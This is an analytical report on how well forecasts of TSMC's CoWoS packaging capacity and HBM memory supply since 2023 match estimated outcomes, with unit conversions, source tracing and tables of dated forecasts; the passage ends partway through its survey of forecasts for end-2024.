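# How well analysts have forecast CoWoS packaging and HBM memory capacity since 2023

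## Deciding what a capacity forecast counts

AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, depend on two scarce inputs besides their logic chips. CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) is the process that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, uses to join logic chips and memory side by side in one package. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips, the type used for a computer's ordinary working memory, placed beside the processor. Both ran short in 2023, when orders for AI chips jumped. Since then, research firms, brokers, trade newspapers and manufacturers have regularly published forecasts of capacity for both.

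People who check AI scenarios rely on these forecasts because a scenario with a given number of accelerators in a given year also implies a quantity of packaging and memory. A shortage of either can limit how fast computing power grows, according to the research institute Epoch AI in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). There are few better sources, since TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity.

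Two such forecasts can differ by a quarter even when they assume TSMC will install exactly the same machines.

### How an accelerator is put together

*AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a report for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the layout of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator in high demand in 2023. A logic die of 814 mm² sits in the middle, with six positions for memory around it. In the common version, five positions hold working 16 GB HBM stacks, 80 GB in all, and the sixth holds a blank piece of silicon that stiffens the package. The die and stacks rest on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The interposer rests on a substrate, which connects the assembly to a circuit board.

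Memory makers build the HBM stacks separately. They stack eight or twelve DRAM dies on a base die that acts as controller and connect the layers with through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical conductors through the silicon. Each stack has a 1,024-bit data bus, sixteen times as wide as that of a module of DDR5, the standard server memory. A circuit board cannot carry connections that dense, so HBM needs packaging such as CoWoS, which nearly all HBM systems used in 2023.

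Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) describe the CoWoS process in *AI Expansion*. TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer, etches the TSVs, fills them with copper and builds up layers of wiring on top. The resulting interposer wafer has no transistors. In the chip-on-wafer (CoW) step, machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on this wafer, an oven melts the solder, resin fills the gaps, and grinding thins the interposer to about 100 micrometres. In the wafer-on-substrate (WoS) step, the packager adds solder bumps to the underside, cuts the wafer into individual packages and fixes each one to its substrate. A "CoWoS wafer" in a forecast is therefore a wafer of interposers, not the wafer on which TSMC printed the logic dies.

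### Why packaging and memory ran short in 2023

TSMC had spare capacity for logic wafers. Demand for PCs and smartphones was weak, and Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC's 5 nm lines, which also make the H100 die, were running at less than 70% of capacity. Nvidia ordered logic wafers well ahead of need and stored them at TSMC until packaging capacity was available. CoWoS and HBM had no spare capacity because AI already accounted for most of their use.

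On TSMC's July 2023 earnings call, chief executive C. C. Wei told analysts that the company could support AI demand in chip fabrication, but that CoWoS capacity was very tight and would probably remain so until towards the end of 2024 (TSMC, 2023). In September, according to TechPowerUp's account of a Nikkei Asia report, the chairman said TSMC was trying to meet about 80% of its customers' needs.

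HBM came from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. SK Hynix had over 95% of the market for HBM3, the generation used in most H100s. Samsung expected to ship HBM3 in the second half of 2023. Micron had backed a rival technology until 2018 and was still producing the older HBM2E. Patel and colleagues doubted Micron's claim that it would go from laggard to leader in 2024. Forecasting HBM supply therefore partly meant predicting which companies would succeed in making the next generation, and when.

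### Run rate, average and growth

Analysts usually quote CoWoS capacity as a year-end run rate, in wafers per month (wpm) for December. While capacity is expanding, that rate exceeds the monthly average for the year, so multiplying it by twelve overstates how many wafers the lines could have processed.

If capacity grows steadily from 40,000 wafers per month at the end of one year to 70,000 at the end of the next, it averages about 55,000, and the lines can process about 660,000 wafers over the year. Multiplying the December rate by twelve gives 840,000, which is 27% too high. A common measure of forecast error is the signed log error, the natural logarithm of outcome divided by forecast, which is positive when supply was underestimated. If a correct forecast of 70,000 for December is mistakenly compared with the year's average of 55,000, it scores −0.24 instead of zero. A correct forecast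 of the average scores +0.24 if it is compared with the December rate.

Using the midpoint assumes that capacity grows steadily through the year. If capacity stays at 40,000 until the end of September and then climbs to 70,000 by December, the year's average is less than 44,000, well below the midpoint of 55,000. Epoch AI draws straight lines between year-end benchmarks and acknowledges that this assumes a smooth ramp.

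Growth rates are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the lines in the example had a capacity of 15,000 wpm a year before they reached 40,000. The year-end rate then grows by 75% in the final year (40,000 to 70,000), while the annual average doubles (27,500 to 55,000). In a May 2024 release carried by TechPowerUp (2024), the market-research firm TrendForce projected that the "total capacity" of TSMC's CoWoS would grow 150% in 2024 and over 70% in 2025, but "total capacity" could mean either the year-end rate or the annual average.

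TSMC's own guidance has been no clearer. On the July 2023 call, Wei declined to give an exact number for the CoWoS capacity being added, but said "roughly probably 2x of the capacity will be added". Taken literally, that would triple capacity. TSMC later corrected the transcript to "CoWoS capacity will be doubled in 2024 vs. 2023", but the correction doesn't specify whether the doubling applies to December capacity or to capacity for the full year.

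The total also changes if a forecast counts the wafers used in chips shipped during a year instead of the wafers packaged that year. Epoch AI assumes that packaging takes place about eight weeks before a chip ships, so the chips shipped in a calendar year use capacity from roughly November to October. When capacity is growing, this earlier period yields fewer wafers than the calendar year. Starting the example year two months earlier lowers its total from 660,000 wafers to about 600,000. Epoch AI's total for chips shipped in 2025, computed this way, is 580,000–625,000 wafers.

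### Whose lines, and what they can do

A capacity figure also depends on whether it counts cleanroom space or only installed tools. In June 2023 TSMC opened a packaging plant in Zhunan with cleanroom space for potentially a million wafers a year, across CoWoS and two other packaging technologies. Patel and colleagues cautioned that it was far from having the tools to process that many. Installed tools can also stand idle, so a forecast of installed capacity can be right even when output is lower than expected. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used 83–86% of CoWoS capacity in each of the last three quarters of 2025. According to its FAQ, the rest could be other customers' chips, unused lines or error in the model.

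A forecast can also cover either TSMC alone or the whole industry. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper with a research arm, projected in June 2025 that global capacity for CoWoS and similar processes would reach 1.313 million wafers in 2026, or about 109,000 a month. It also projected 88,000 wpm for TSMC at the end of 2026. The two forecasts are consistent. DIGITIMES classed 28% of the global total as "CoWoS-like", which leaves about 945,000 wafers of CoWoS itself, or 79,000 a month. Its 26% growth rate for TSMC implies about 70,000 wpm at the end of 2025, and the average of 70,000 and 88,000 is also 79,000. The headline growth rates don't conflict either, because the 48% is for global annual capacity and the 26% is for TSMC's year-end monthly rate.

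The gap between TSMC's capacity and the industry's has widened since. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites an Economic Daily News estimate of 120,000–140,000 wafers per month at TSMC in 2026, plus 50,000–60,000 of new capacity at its partners. Counting the partners raises the total by roughly 40%.

Those partners are outside packaging and test companies (OSATs) such as ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor, and their wafers are not always comparable with TSMC's. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026), citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that OSATs have long done the wafer-on-substrate step under licence from TSMC but only limited volumes of chip-on-wafer. When an OSAT only finishes wafers that TSMC has already populated with chips, adding its capacity to TSMC's counts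 the same wafers twice. TSMC has now reportedly decided to outsource much more of the chip-on-wafer step, and that capacity does add to the total. To do the entire job, an OSAT still has to buy silicon interposers from a foundry, as Patel and colleagues noted in 2023.

CoWoS also comes in variants. CoWoS-S, the original, uses one continuous silicon interposer. CoWoS-L embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded interposer, which allows larger packages, and CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. Nvidia first used CoWoS-L for its Blackwell generation, which TechInsights confirmed by taking apart a B200 for its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). Capacity for each variant can change. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that CoWoS-S capacity would convert to CoWoS-L, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia shifts to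 CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*. But conversion takes time, and a figure for total capacity can hide a shortage of one variant. Epoch AI cites industry reports that in mid-2025 CoWoS-S inventory built up while CoWoS-L supply stayed tight.

### Four ways to count memory

Forecasters count HBM in wafers per month, stacks, gigabytes or dollars, and moving between these takes an assumption each time.

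Wafers per month here means DRAM wafers for HBM, which are different from CoWoS wafers. The amount of usable memory they produce depends on how many stacks work. TrendForce's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (2024) put the TSV yield of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, at only 40–60% that May. The same wafers produce 50% more memory at a 60% yield than at 40%.

An eight-layer HBM3 stack holds 16 GB and a twelve-layer one holds 24 GB, so equal numbers of stacks can hold different amounts of memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported around 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US export controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes 16 GB per stack and $12–15 per GB, which gives 112 million GB worth $1.3–1.7 billion. If each stack held 24 GB, the total would be 168 million GB, worth $2.0–2.5 billion at the same prices.

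Gigabytes are the most useful unit for counting chips, since each accelerator needs a known amount of memory. Dollars are the most common unit, partly because memory makers describe the market in dollars, and Epoch AI measures HBM supply by value to match such statements. But revenue depends on price as well as volume. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM would make up 5% of DRAM capacity in bits that year but more than 20% of DRAM's market value, because it cost about five times as much as DDR5.

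Prices also change after a forecast is published. Nvidia opened talks on its 2026 purchases in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power, and the initial HBM3E prices were significantly below those of 2025. Then ordinary DRAM ran short, suppliers reopened the contracts, and by December TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) forecast a slight rise. If a forecaster had assumed in May that volume would grow 50% and prices would fall 20%, the revenue forecast would have been 20% growth. With flat prices, the same volume would increase revenue by 50%, and the forecast would look far too low even though its volume was right.

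### From wafers to chips

Two formulas, rearranged from those in Epoch AI's methodology, connect capacity to accelerators:

> chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
>
> HBM needed (GB) = chips × gigabytes per chip ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work. The memory formula includes it because when a package fails, its HBM is scrapped too. Epoch AI uses 95–99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat less for CoWoS-L.

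For example, 1,000 CoWoS wafers with 16 packages each would produce 15,200 working chips at a 95% yield. If each package carries 192 GB of HBM, as Nvidia's B200 does, the packager needs memory for all 16,000 packages, including those that fail, or about 3.07 million GB. At $15 per GB, the central price in Epoch AI's breakdown of the B200's cost, that memory costs about $46 million.

Packages per wafer is the number in this calculation most likely to become outdated, because interposers are getting larger. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². TSMC's *CoWoS* product page lists the largest CoWoS-S interposer at about 2,700 mm², so by area alone at most 26 fit. The CoWoS-L interposer planned for 2026 measures 4,719 mm², according to AnandTech's *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips*, and at most 14 fit. Real counts are lower because rectangular interposers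 leave unused space at the edge of a round wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's roadmap includes interposers of 14 reticles before the end of the decade (a reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine exposes at once, 26 × 33 mm). At most five of these would fit on a wafer.

If the package in the example is larger, so that only 10 fit on a wafer, and each carries 288 GB of memory, the same 1,000 wafers give 9,500 chips, down 37.5%, while the HBM requirement falls only 6%, to 2.88 million GB. Someone who still assumed 16 packages per wafer would overstate the number of chips by 60%, even with a perfect wafer forecast. Ten per wafer is plausible for current products. Morgan Stanley projected, according to SemiMedia, that Nvidia would use about 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and ship 5.4 million chips, or roughly nine per wafer, though some of those wafers were for other products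 such as CPUs.

A wafer of B200s can supply more computing power than a wafer of H100s even though it carries fewer packages, because each B200 package holds two logic dies of about 800 mm² each and an H100 package holds one. A wafer forecast therefore usually needs one more conversion, into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

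## Establishing what was actually built

Scoring a forecast requires a figure for the capacity that was actually built. TSMC does not publish one for CoWoS, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates. The fullest set is Epoch AI's component dataset, which covers every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of packaging and memory, separately estimates how much of each the four largest US designers of AI chips used, and divides use by supply.

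### The year-end figures for CoWoS

Epoch AI estimates supply from TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity at four year-ends: 13,000–16,000 wafers per month in 2023, 35,000–40,000 in 2024, 65,000–75,000 in 2025 and 90,000–110,000 in 2026. It assumes capacity changes linearly between year-ends and adds up the months. Using the midpoint of each range gives about 312,000 wafers for 2024 and 645,000 for 2025. Epoch AI cites SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, for all four ranges, with TrendForce as a second source for 2025 and DIGITIMES for 2026.

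The SemiWiki source is a single post, Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*. It lists the same four ranges but labels the last two "2025e" and "2026e", where "e" means estimate. Nenni took the material from a newsletter, SEMI Vision, and gave no method. The name of the post's image file is a timestamp for 31 December 2024, and three days later SemiMedia (2025) repeated the ranges for 2025 and 2026 as projections. The figure Epoch AI uses as the outcome for the end of 2025 is therefore a forecast made about a year earlier.

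The TrendForce article that best fits the 2025 anchor, *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025), has the same weakness. Published on 2 January, it relayed an estimate from Economic Daily News that monthly capacity "could reach" 75,000 wafers that year. About half of that capacity did not yet exist. The estimate included lines in a Tainan plant that TSMC had bought from Innolux and that was not due to begin small-scale production until the end of 2025.

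The two sources may not be independent. In mid-December, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) had relayed figures from another newspaper, Commercial Times: 35,000 wpm for 2024, 70,000 for the end of 2025 and 90,000 for the end of 2026. That article and Nenni's post probably had a common source, since they share several details, including the permit that the Zhunan plant received on 3 December and a floor area in Tainan big enough for 40,000–50,000 wafers a month. The low end of the 2025 anchor is older still, since DIGITIMES forecast in August 2024 that capacity would exceed 65,000 wpm in the fourth quarter of 2025.

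Because of this circularity, a December 2024 forecast of 70,000 wpm has a signed log error of zero against the midpoint of the 2025 anchor, which is the same number, whatever TSMC went on to install. Even if the true figure lies within the anchor's range, the forecast's error could be anywhere between −0.07 and +0.07.

The 2024 anchor is better, because Nenni did not mark it as an estimate and posted it as the year ended. It still matches earlier forecasts, so it may only repeat them. In October, TrendForce (2024) relayed a supply-chain figure of 35,000–40,000 wpm for that year, and in April the firm had forecast nearly 40,000 by year-end. But other figures from around then agree. In November, according to SemiMedia, Citi's analysts put TSMC's current capacity at 30,000–40,000 wpm. In February 2025, SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* (2025) cited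 industry insiders who put it at over 35,000 for the end of 2024, made up of roughly 20,000 of CoWoS-S and 10,000–15,000 of CoWoS-L. These sources may all have been talking to the same equipment suppliers.

There is less evidence for 2023. TechPowerUp reported that TrendForce's April 2024 forecast of nearly 40,000 wafers a month was a 150% increase on the year before. That implies about 16,000 at the end of 2023, the top of Epoch AI's range of 13,000–16,000. During 2023, TrendForce also cited analysts' estimate that CoWoS production would reach 110,000 units that year. If those units are wafers, the estimate averages about 9,200 a month, which is compatible with Epoch AI's range for December if much of the growth came late in the year.

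TSMC's public statements describe growth. In October 2024, according to TrendForce, the company described capacity as doubling in both 2024 and 2025. Doubling 13,000–16,000 wpm twice would give only 52,000–64,000 wpm at the end of 2025, just under the anchor. This is a weak objection to the anchor, because "doubling" is imprecise and the company may have meant annual totals. But it does favor the low end, and TSMC is the only source that knew the actual capacity.

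### Working back from chips sold

Epoch AI's estimate of use is the most useful check available because it does not depend on anyone's capacity figure. It starts from the number of chips of each type sold in a quarter, inferred largely from company revenue. Chips ship eight weeks after packaging, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of those chips to the previous quarter's packaging and one-third to the same quarter's.

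It then adds chips that were packaged but don't appear in sales. These include 600,000–700,000 H20s, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market that US export restrictions stranded in April 2025, and about 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported in Nvidia's inventory at the end of that year. Finally, it converts the total from chips into wafers.

By this calculation, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 83% in the second quarter, then was 86% in the third and 84% in the fourth.

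The high figures suggest that the anchor for the end of 2024 is neither much too low nor much too high. If capacity had been a fifth lower, the four designers would have used more than 120% of it, which is impossible unless Epoch AI has badly overcounted their chips. If capacity had been much higher, lines would have stood idle while TSMC was telling customers it could not meet demand. The true number may be a few percent above the anchor, since 98% leaves almost nothing for Intel and the other customers. The 99% figure for the first quarter of 2025 is less reliable than it looks. When Epoch AI reruns its model with random values from each input's range, the designers use more than the total supply in a meaningful share of the runs.

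For the end of 2025, the same method gives only a minimum capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 wafers in 2025, or 58.5% of supply, so total supply in the model is about 644,000. The four designers' 87% share is about 560,000 wafers. If they were the only customers, every line was full, and capacity grew in a straight line from 37,500 wpm, TSMC would have needed about 56,000 wpm by December to process those wafers. If Intel and smaller customers took another 5% of supply, their share in Nenni's breakdown of 2025 demand, the minimum rises to about 61,000 wpm.

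Chip sales rule out a capacity of 45,000 wafers per month if the wafer counts are right, but they can't show whether it was 62,000 or 75,000. TSMC may have used the unaccounted-for capacity for other customers' products, left it idle, or never installed it. Epoch AI advises reading its "Other" category as a directional signal and does not treat it as a measure of spare capacity.

The floor also depends on the conversion from chips to wafers. A 10% error in the number of wafers used shifts the floor by more than 9,000 wpm. Packaging yield is a small part of that risk. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported a figure within the range that Epoch AI assumes for CoWoS-S, and a three-point error in yield changes the number of wafers by only about 3%. The number of packages per wafer is a larger potential source of error, because Epoch AI has to infer the size of each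 interposer from the dies and memory stacks on it.

Other analysts' estimates of customers' wafers mostly agree with Epoch AI's:

| Customer and year | Epoch AI, wafers | Other estimate, wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan, all of Broadcom) |
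| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research); 96,000 (JP Morgan, all of Broadcom) |

Broadcom helps design Google's chips and has other customers too, which may explain part of the gap in the Google rows. These comparisons test how many wafers each customer used, not how many TSMC could have processed. Epoch AI also compares its market shares with SemiWiki's. The two sets are close for AMD and Google, but SemiWiki's shares come from the same post as the capacity anchors, so they add little independent evidence.

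Epoch AI's own totals are not fully consistent. It attributes 187,000 wafers, or 53.4% of supply, to Nvidia in 2024, which implies a total of about 350,000, well above the 312,000 from the midpoints. Elsewhere in its methodology, capacity rises 69%, from about 39,000 wpm at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, while the midpoints of its anchors rise 87%. In a companion analysis, Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of 2025 CoWoS capacity at over 90% instead of 87%. The different supply window alone could explain that gap, because 560,000 wafers is 87% of the calendar-year total but about 93% of the smaller total for chips shipped in 2025.

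The research firm IDC (2024) also gave annual totals, saying in December 2024 that TSMC aimed to expand from 330,000 wafers in 2024 to 660,000 in 2025. Both numbers are close to what the anchors imply, but the second was a target, so it doesn't show what TSMC built in 2025.

### TSMC's packaging revenue

TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that advanced packaging made up about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$3,809 billion for 2025, up 31.6% from 2024. Advanced packaging therefore brought in about NT$230 billion in 2024 and a little over NT$380 billion in 2025, an increase of roughly 65–75%.

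If the anchors are right, CoWoS capacity, averaged over the year, more than doubled in 2025. TSMC's advanced packaging revenue grew more slowly, which can be consistent with the anchors because it also covers InFO (integrated fan-out), another packaging process, and, according to TSMC's investor-relations director, testing. At 31–32 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, that revenue was roughly $7 billion in 2024 and $12 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS wafers for the four designers it covers cost $4.0 billion in 2024 and $8.3 billion in 2025. Subtracting those amounts leaves about $3 billion in 2024 and $4 billion in 2025, which is plausible for InFO, testing and some smaller CoWoS customers.

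The accounts are thus compatible with CoWoS use doubling in 2025, but they can't confirm it. The calculation relies on wafer prices that Epoch AI assumed ($12,000 for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L), and "about 8%" could be off by half a point, or some $450 million.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is easier to estimate because its makers reveal more about their sales. Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share to get the size of the market. SK Hynix said HBM was roughly 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron said its HBM revenue passed $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025 and reached nearly $2 billion two quarters later. The market shares come from Counterpoint Research, and the result is sensitive to them. If a supplier has $2 billion of revenue, a 20% share implies a market of $10 billion, while an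 18% share implies $11.1 billion.

Epoch AI takes its annual totals from Micron, which put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. The quarterly figures, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 35.1 |

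The yearly sums match Micron's totals, but Epoch AI checked its quarterly figures against those totals as it built them, so the match doesn't independently confirm the estimate. The quarterly pattern has some outside support. Epoch AI cites a reported contraction in HBM shipments in early 2025, when its estimate dips. The four designers in its estimate account for only 64% of supply in the last quarter of 2024, which leaves about $2.65 billion for everyone else. Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM at the time, ahead of US export controls. In the next quarter, with the controls in force, the amount left for everyone else fell to about $940 million.

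These figures are for sales, whereas most forecasts are for capacity. The difference is small when suppliers sell all they can make, as they roughly did in late 2025. The four designers took 92% of supply in the third quarter and 97% in the fourth, although the fourth-quarter figure depends heavily on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory.

A count in gigabytes or stacks would avoid the effect of changing prices, but the only one in Epoch AI's methodology is the SemiAnalysis estimate of Samsung's 7 million stacks for China in December 2024. The alternative is to divide revenue by an assumed price. At $12–15 per gigabyte, $18 billion of revenue corresponds to 1.2–1.5 billion GB, and $35 billion to 2.3–2.9 billion GB. The uncertainty in price alone makes the high end of each range about 25% larger than the low end. Both ranges also assume that the same prices apply to every generation of HBM,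 which is doubtful.

### Provisional figures for 2026

Reports from late October 2026 seem to disagree about TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives over 106,000 wafers a month, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs*, citing China Times, gives more than 130,000 for 2026 and 200,000 for 2027.

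The lower figure for 2026 is an annual average, while the 130,000 appears to be a year-end rate. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026) traces the lower figure to Goldman Sachs, which projected 1.275 million wafers for the whole of 2026, or about 106,000 a month. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), relaying the Taiwanese outlet TechNews in September, gave 130,000 as the figure for the end of 2026.

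The gap nearly closes when both figures are put on the same basis. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 wpm at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, the year's total would be 1.2 million wafers, 6% below Goldman's. With the same starting point and a steady rise, Goldman's total implies a December rate of about 142,000 wpm, slightly above the 120,000–140,000 that TrendForce relayed in June. Mistaking Goldman's monthly average for a year-end rate would give a difference of 0.20 in log terms, mostly because the two figures measure different things.

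Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* also presented Goldman's projection as fact. Working from the Tom's Hardware article, it reported that monthly capacity "stood at" more than 106,000 wafers in 2026, though the year had not ended. A later researcher could easily mistake the figure for an outcome.

All these figures exceed what Epoch AI's anchors imply. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 100,000 wpm, it would yield only 1.02 million wafers in 2026, 58% more than in 2025. TSMC's revenue guidance also points to a higher number. In January the company expected advanced packaging to reach a low-teens percentage of revenue in 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* reports that by October it expected total revenue to grow 44% in US dollars. If "low-teens" means 12–13%, packaging revenue would grow by roughly 65–85%.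 Price and product mix could account for some of that growth, so it is supporting evidence at best. Tom's Hardware reports that equipment lead times are now as long as eight months, so TSMC may miss the year-end figure if tools arrive late.

HBM has no comparable figure for 2026, because Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 and the suppliers have not yet reported a full year. Le Comptoir du Hardware reports that SK Hynix's executives expect demand to exceed supply until 2030, so this year's sales, once known, should again be a reasonable guide to output.

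### Outcomes and how far to trust them

In the table below, "good" means a seller's disclosure and a second estimate agree. "Fair" means the figure is an estimate made around the time, with some separate check. "Weak" means the figure comes from an earlier forecast or depends on an assumed conversion. The 2026 entries are provisional, so scores based on them will have to change when better figures appear.

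| Quantity | Outcome estimate | Evidence | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, end of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 wpm | Fair to weak | Estimates made later; TrendForce's growth rate implies about 16,000 |
| CoWoS, end of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 wpm | Fair | Several estimates from the time; chip sales imply nearly full lines |
| CoWoS, end of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 wpm | Weak | Forecasts from 2024 and January 2025; chip sales support only a floor of about 56,000 |
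| CoWoS capacity, all of 2024 | 310,000–350,000 wafers | Fair | Follows from the anchors; most of it visible in chip sales |
| CoWoS wafers used by four designers, 2025 | About 560,000 | Fair | Derived from chip sales; close to other analysts' figures for most customers |
| CoWoS capacity, all of 2025 | About 645,000 wafers | Weak | Depends on the end-2025 anchor |
| CoWoS, end of 2026 | 120,000–140,000 wpm | Provisional | Press and analyst projections, some probably repeating one another |
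| CoWoS capacity, all of 2026 | 1.2–1.275 million wafers | Provisional | Goldman's projection, and a straight line to 130,000 wpm |
| HBM sales, 2024 | $18 billion | Fair to good | Micron's market estimate, with supplier revenue as a check |
| HBM sales, 2025 | $35–36 billion | Good | Micron and Goldman Sachs agree |
| HBM sales by quarter | $2.5 billion rising to $11.2 billion | Fair | Depends on estimated market shares |
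| HBM volume, 2024 | 1.2–1.5 billion GB | Weak | Revenue divided by an assumed price |
| HBM volume, 2025 | 2.3–2.9 billion GB | Weak | Revenue divided by an assumed price |
| HBM, 2026 | None yet | – | Suppliers have not reported the full year |

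## Collecting the CoWoS forecasts by date: TrendForce, brokers, the trade press and TSMC

The publication that reports a CoWoS forecast often didn't make it. Typically, the number comes from a broker or an equipment supplier, a Taiwanese newspaper reports it, and an English-language site summarises the newspaper's article. TrendForce is the most confusing source because it publishes both its own forecasts and other people's.

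### TrendForce's research and TrendForce News

TrendForce's analysts publish their findings in press releases, whose headlines usually end with "Says TrendForce". TrendForce News summarises press reports, many of them Taiwanese, and "operates independently from our research team", according to the notice on its pages. Its headlines carry a "News" tag, and its articles end with a list of the publications they draw on.

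The estimate of 120,000–140,000 wpm for 2026 that TrendForce News relayed in June 2026 is from the Economic Daily News and is not TrendForce's own forecast. A Chinese-language account, 世界新聞網's *台積電號召夥伴 加入衝刺先進封裝*, describes it as an inference from supply-chain information. The TrendForce News article cites TrendForce's researchers only for TSMC's plan to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027. That claim comes from TrendForce's 30 April release, *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), which gives no number of wafers.

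Other sites lose the distinction altogether. In October 2024 MoneyDJ, a Taiwanese financial news service, published supply-chain figures for 2024 to 2026. TechPowerUp's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* repeated them under a headline that credits TrendForce, although the text credits MoneyDJ. TechSpot carried the same figures and attributed them only to "the report". Someone who found all three versions could easily mistake one forecast for three.

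In the tables below, "via" separates the forecaster from the publication that relayed the number. Many reports give a year but no month. A dagger (†) marks those figures, which are most naturally read as year-end rates.

### The end of 2023

In June 2023, TrendForce's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023) projected that TSMC would reach 12,000 wpm by the end of the year. DIGITIMES reported that TSMC had 8,000 wpm at the time and planned to have 11,000 by December, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*. In late August, the newspaper Liberty Times put capacity at 10,000 wpm and the most TSMC could reach by year-end at 12,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Partners with ASE and Siliconware to Boost CoWoS Packaging Capacities* (2023).

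| Forecast made | Forecaster | wpm | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | DIGITIMES, via Tom's Hardware | 11,000 | TSMC |
| 21 June 2023 | TrendForce research | 12,000 | TSMC |
| 25 August 2023 | Liberty Times, via TrendForce News | Up to 12,000 | TSMC; 3,000 more at other suppliers |

### The end of 2024

Forecasts for the end of 2024 more than doubled in about half a year. In June 2023 DIGITIMES reported a plan for 14,500–16,600 wpm, and Tom's Hardware mentioned an earlier rumour of 20,000. TrendForce expected advanced packaging capacity to grow 30–40% in 2024. Applying that rate to its own figure of 12,000 wpm gives 15,600–16,800, close to DIGITIMES's range. The comparison is loose because TrendForce did not limit its growth rate to TSMC or CoWoS.

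By mid-August JP Morgan was forecasting 28,000–30,000 wafers per month, according to a Commercial Times report summarised in TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023). Nine days later Liberty Times reported that TSMC was aiming for 25,000. TSMC's July guidance was for a doubling, which from a base of 12,000 gives roughly the same figure, so Liberty Times may have been restating that guidance.

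Late in 2023, UDN, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that TSMC had raised its 2024 target by 20%, to 35,000 wafers per month (Tyson, *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand*). That implies an earlier target of about 29,000, the middle of JP Morgan's range. JP Morgan had probably learned TSMC's August plan, which TSMC then raised.

In April 2024, TrendForce's *Demand for NVIDIA's Blackwell Platform Expected to Boost TSMC's CoWoS Total Capacity* (Kung, 2024) forecast nearly 40,000 wpm by year-end, about two and a half times the level implied by the growth rate TrendForce gave ten months earlier. Later forecasts stayed close to that number, with MoneyDJ giving 35,000–40,000 in October and a 2024 TechPowerUp news post giving more than 40,000.

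| Forecast made | Forecaster | wpm | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | DIGITIMES, via Tom's Hardware | 14,500–16,600 | TSMC |
| 21 June 2023 | TrendForce research | 15,600–16,800, implied by 30–40% growth | Advanced packaging in general |
| 16 August 2023 | JP Morgan, via TrendForce News | 28,000–30,000 | TSMC |
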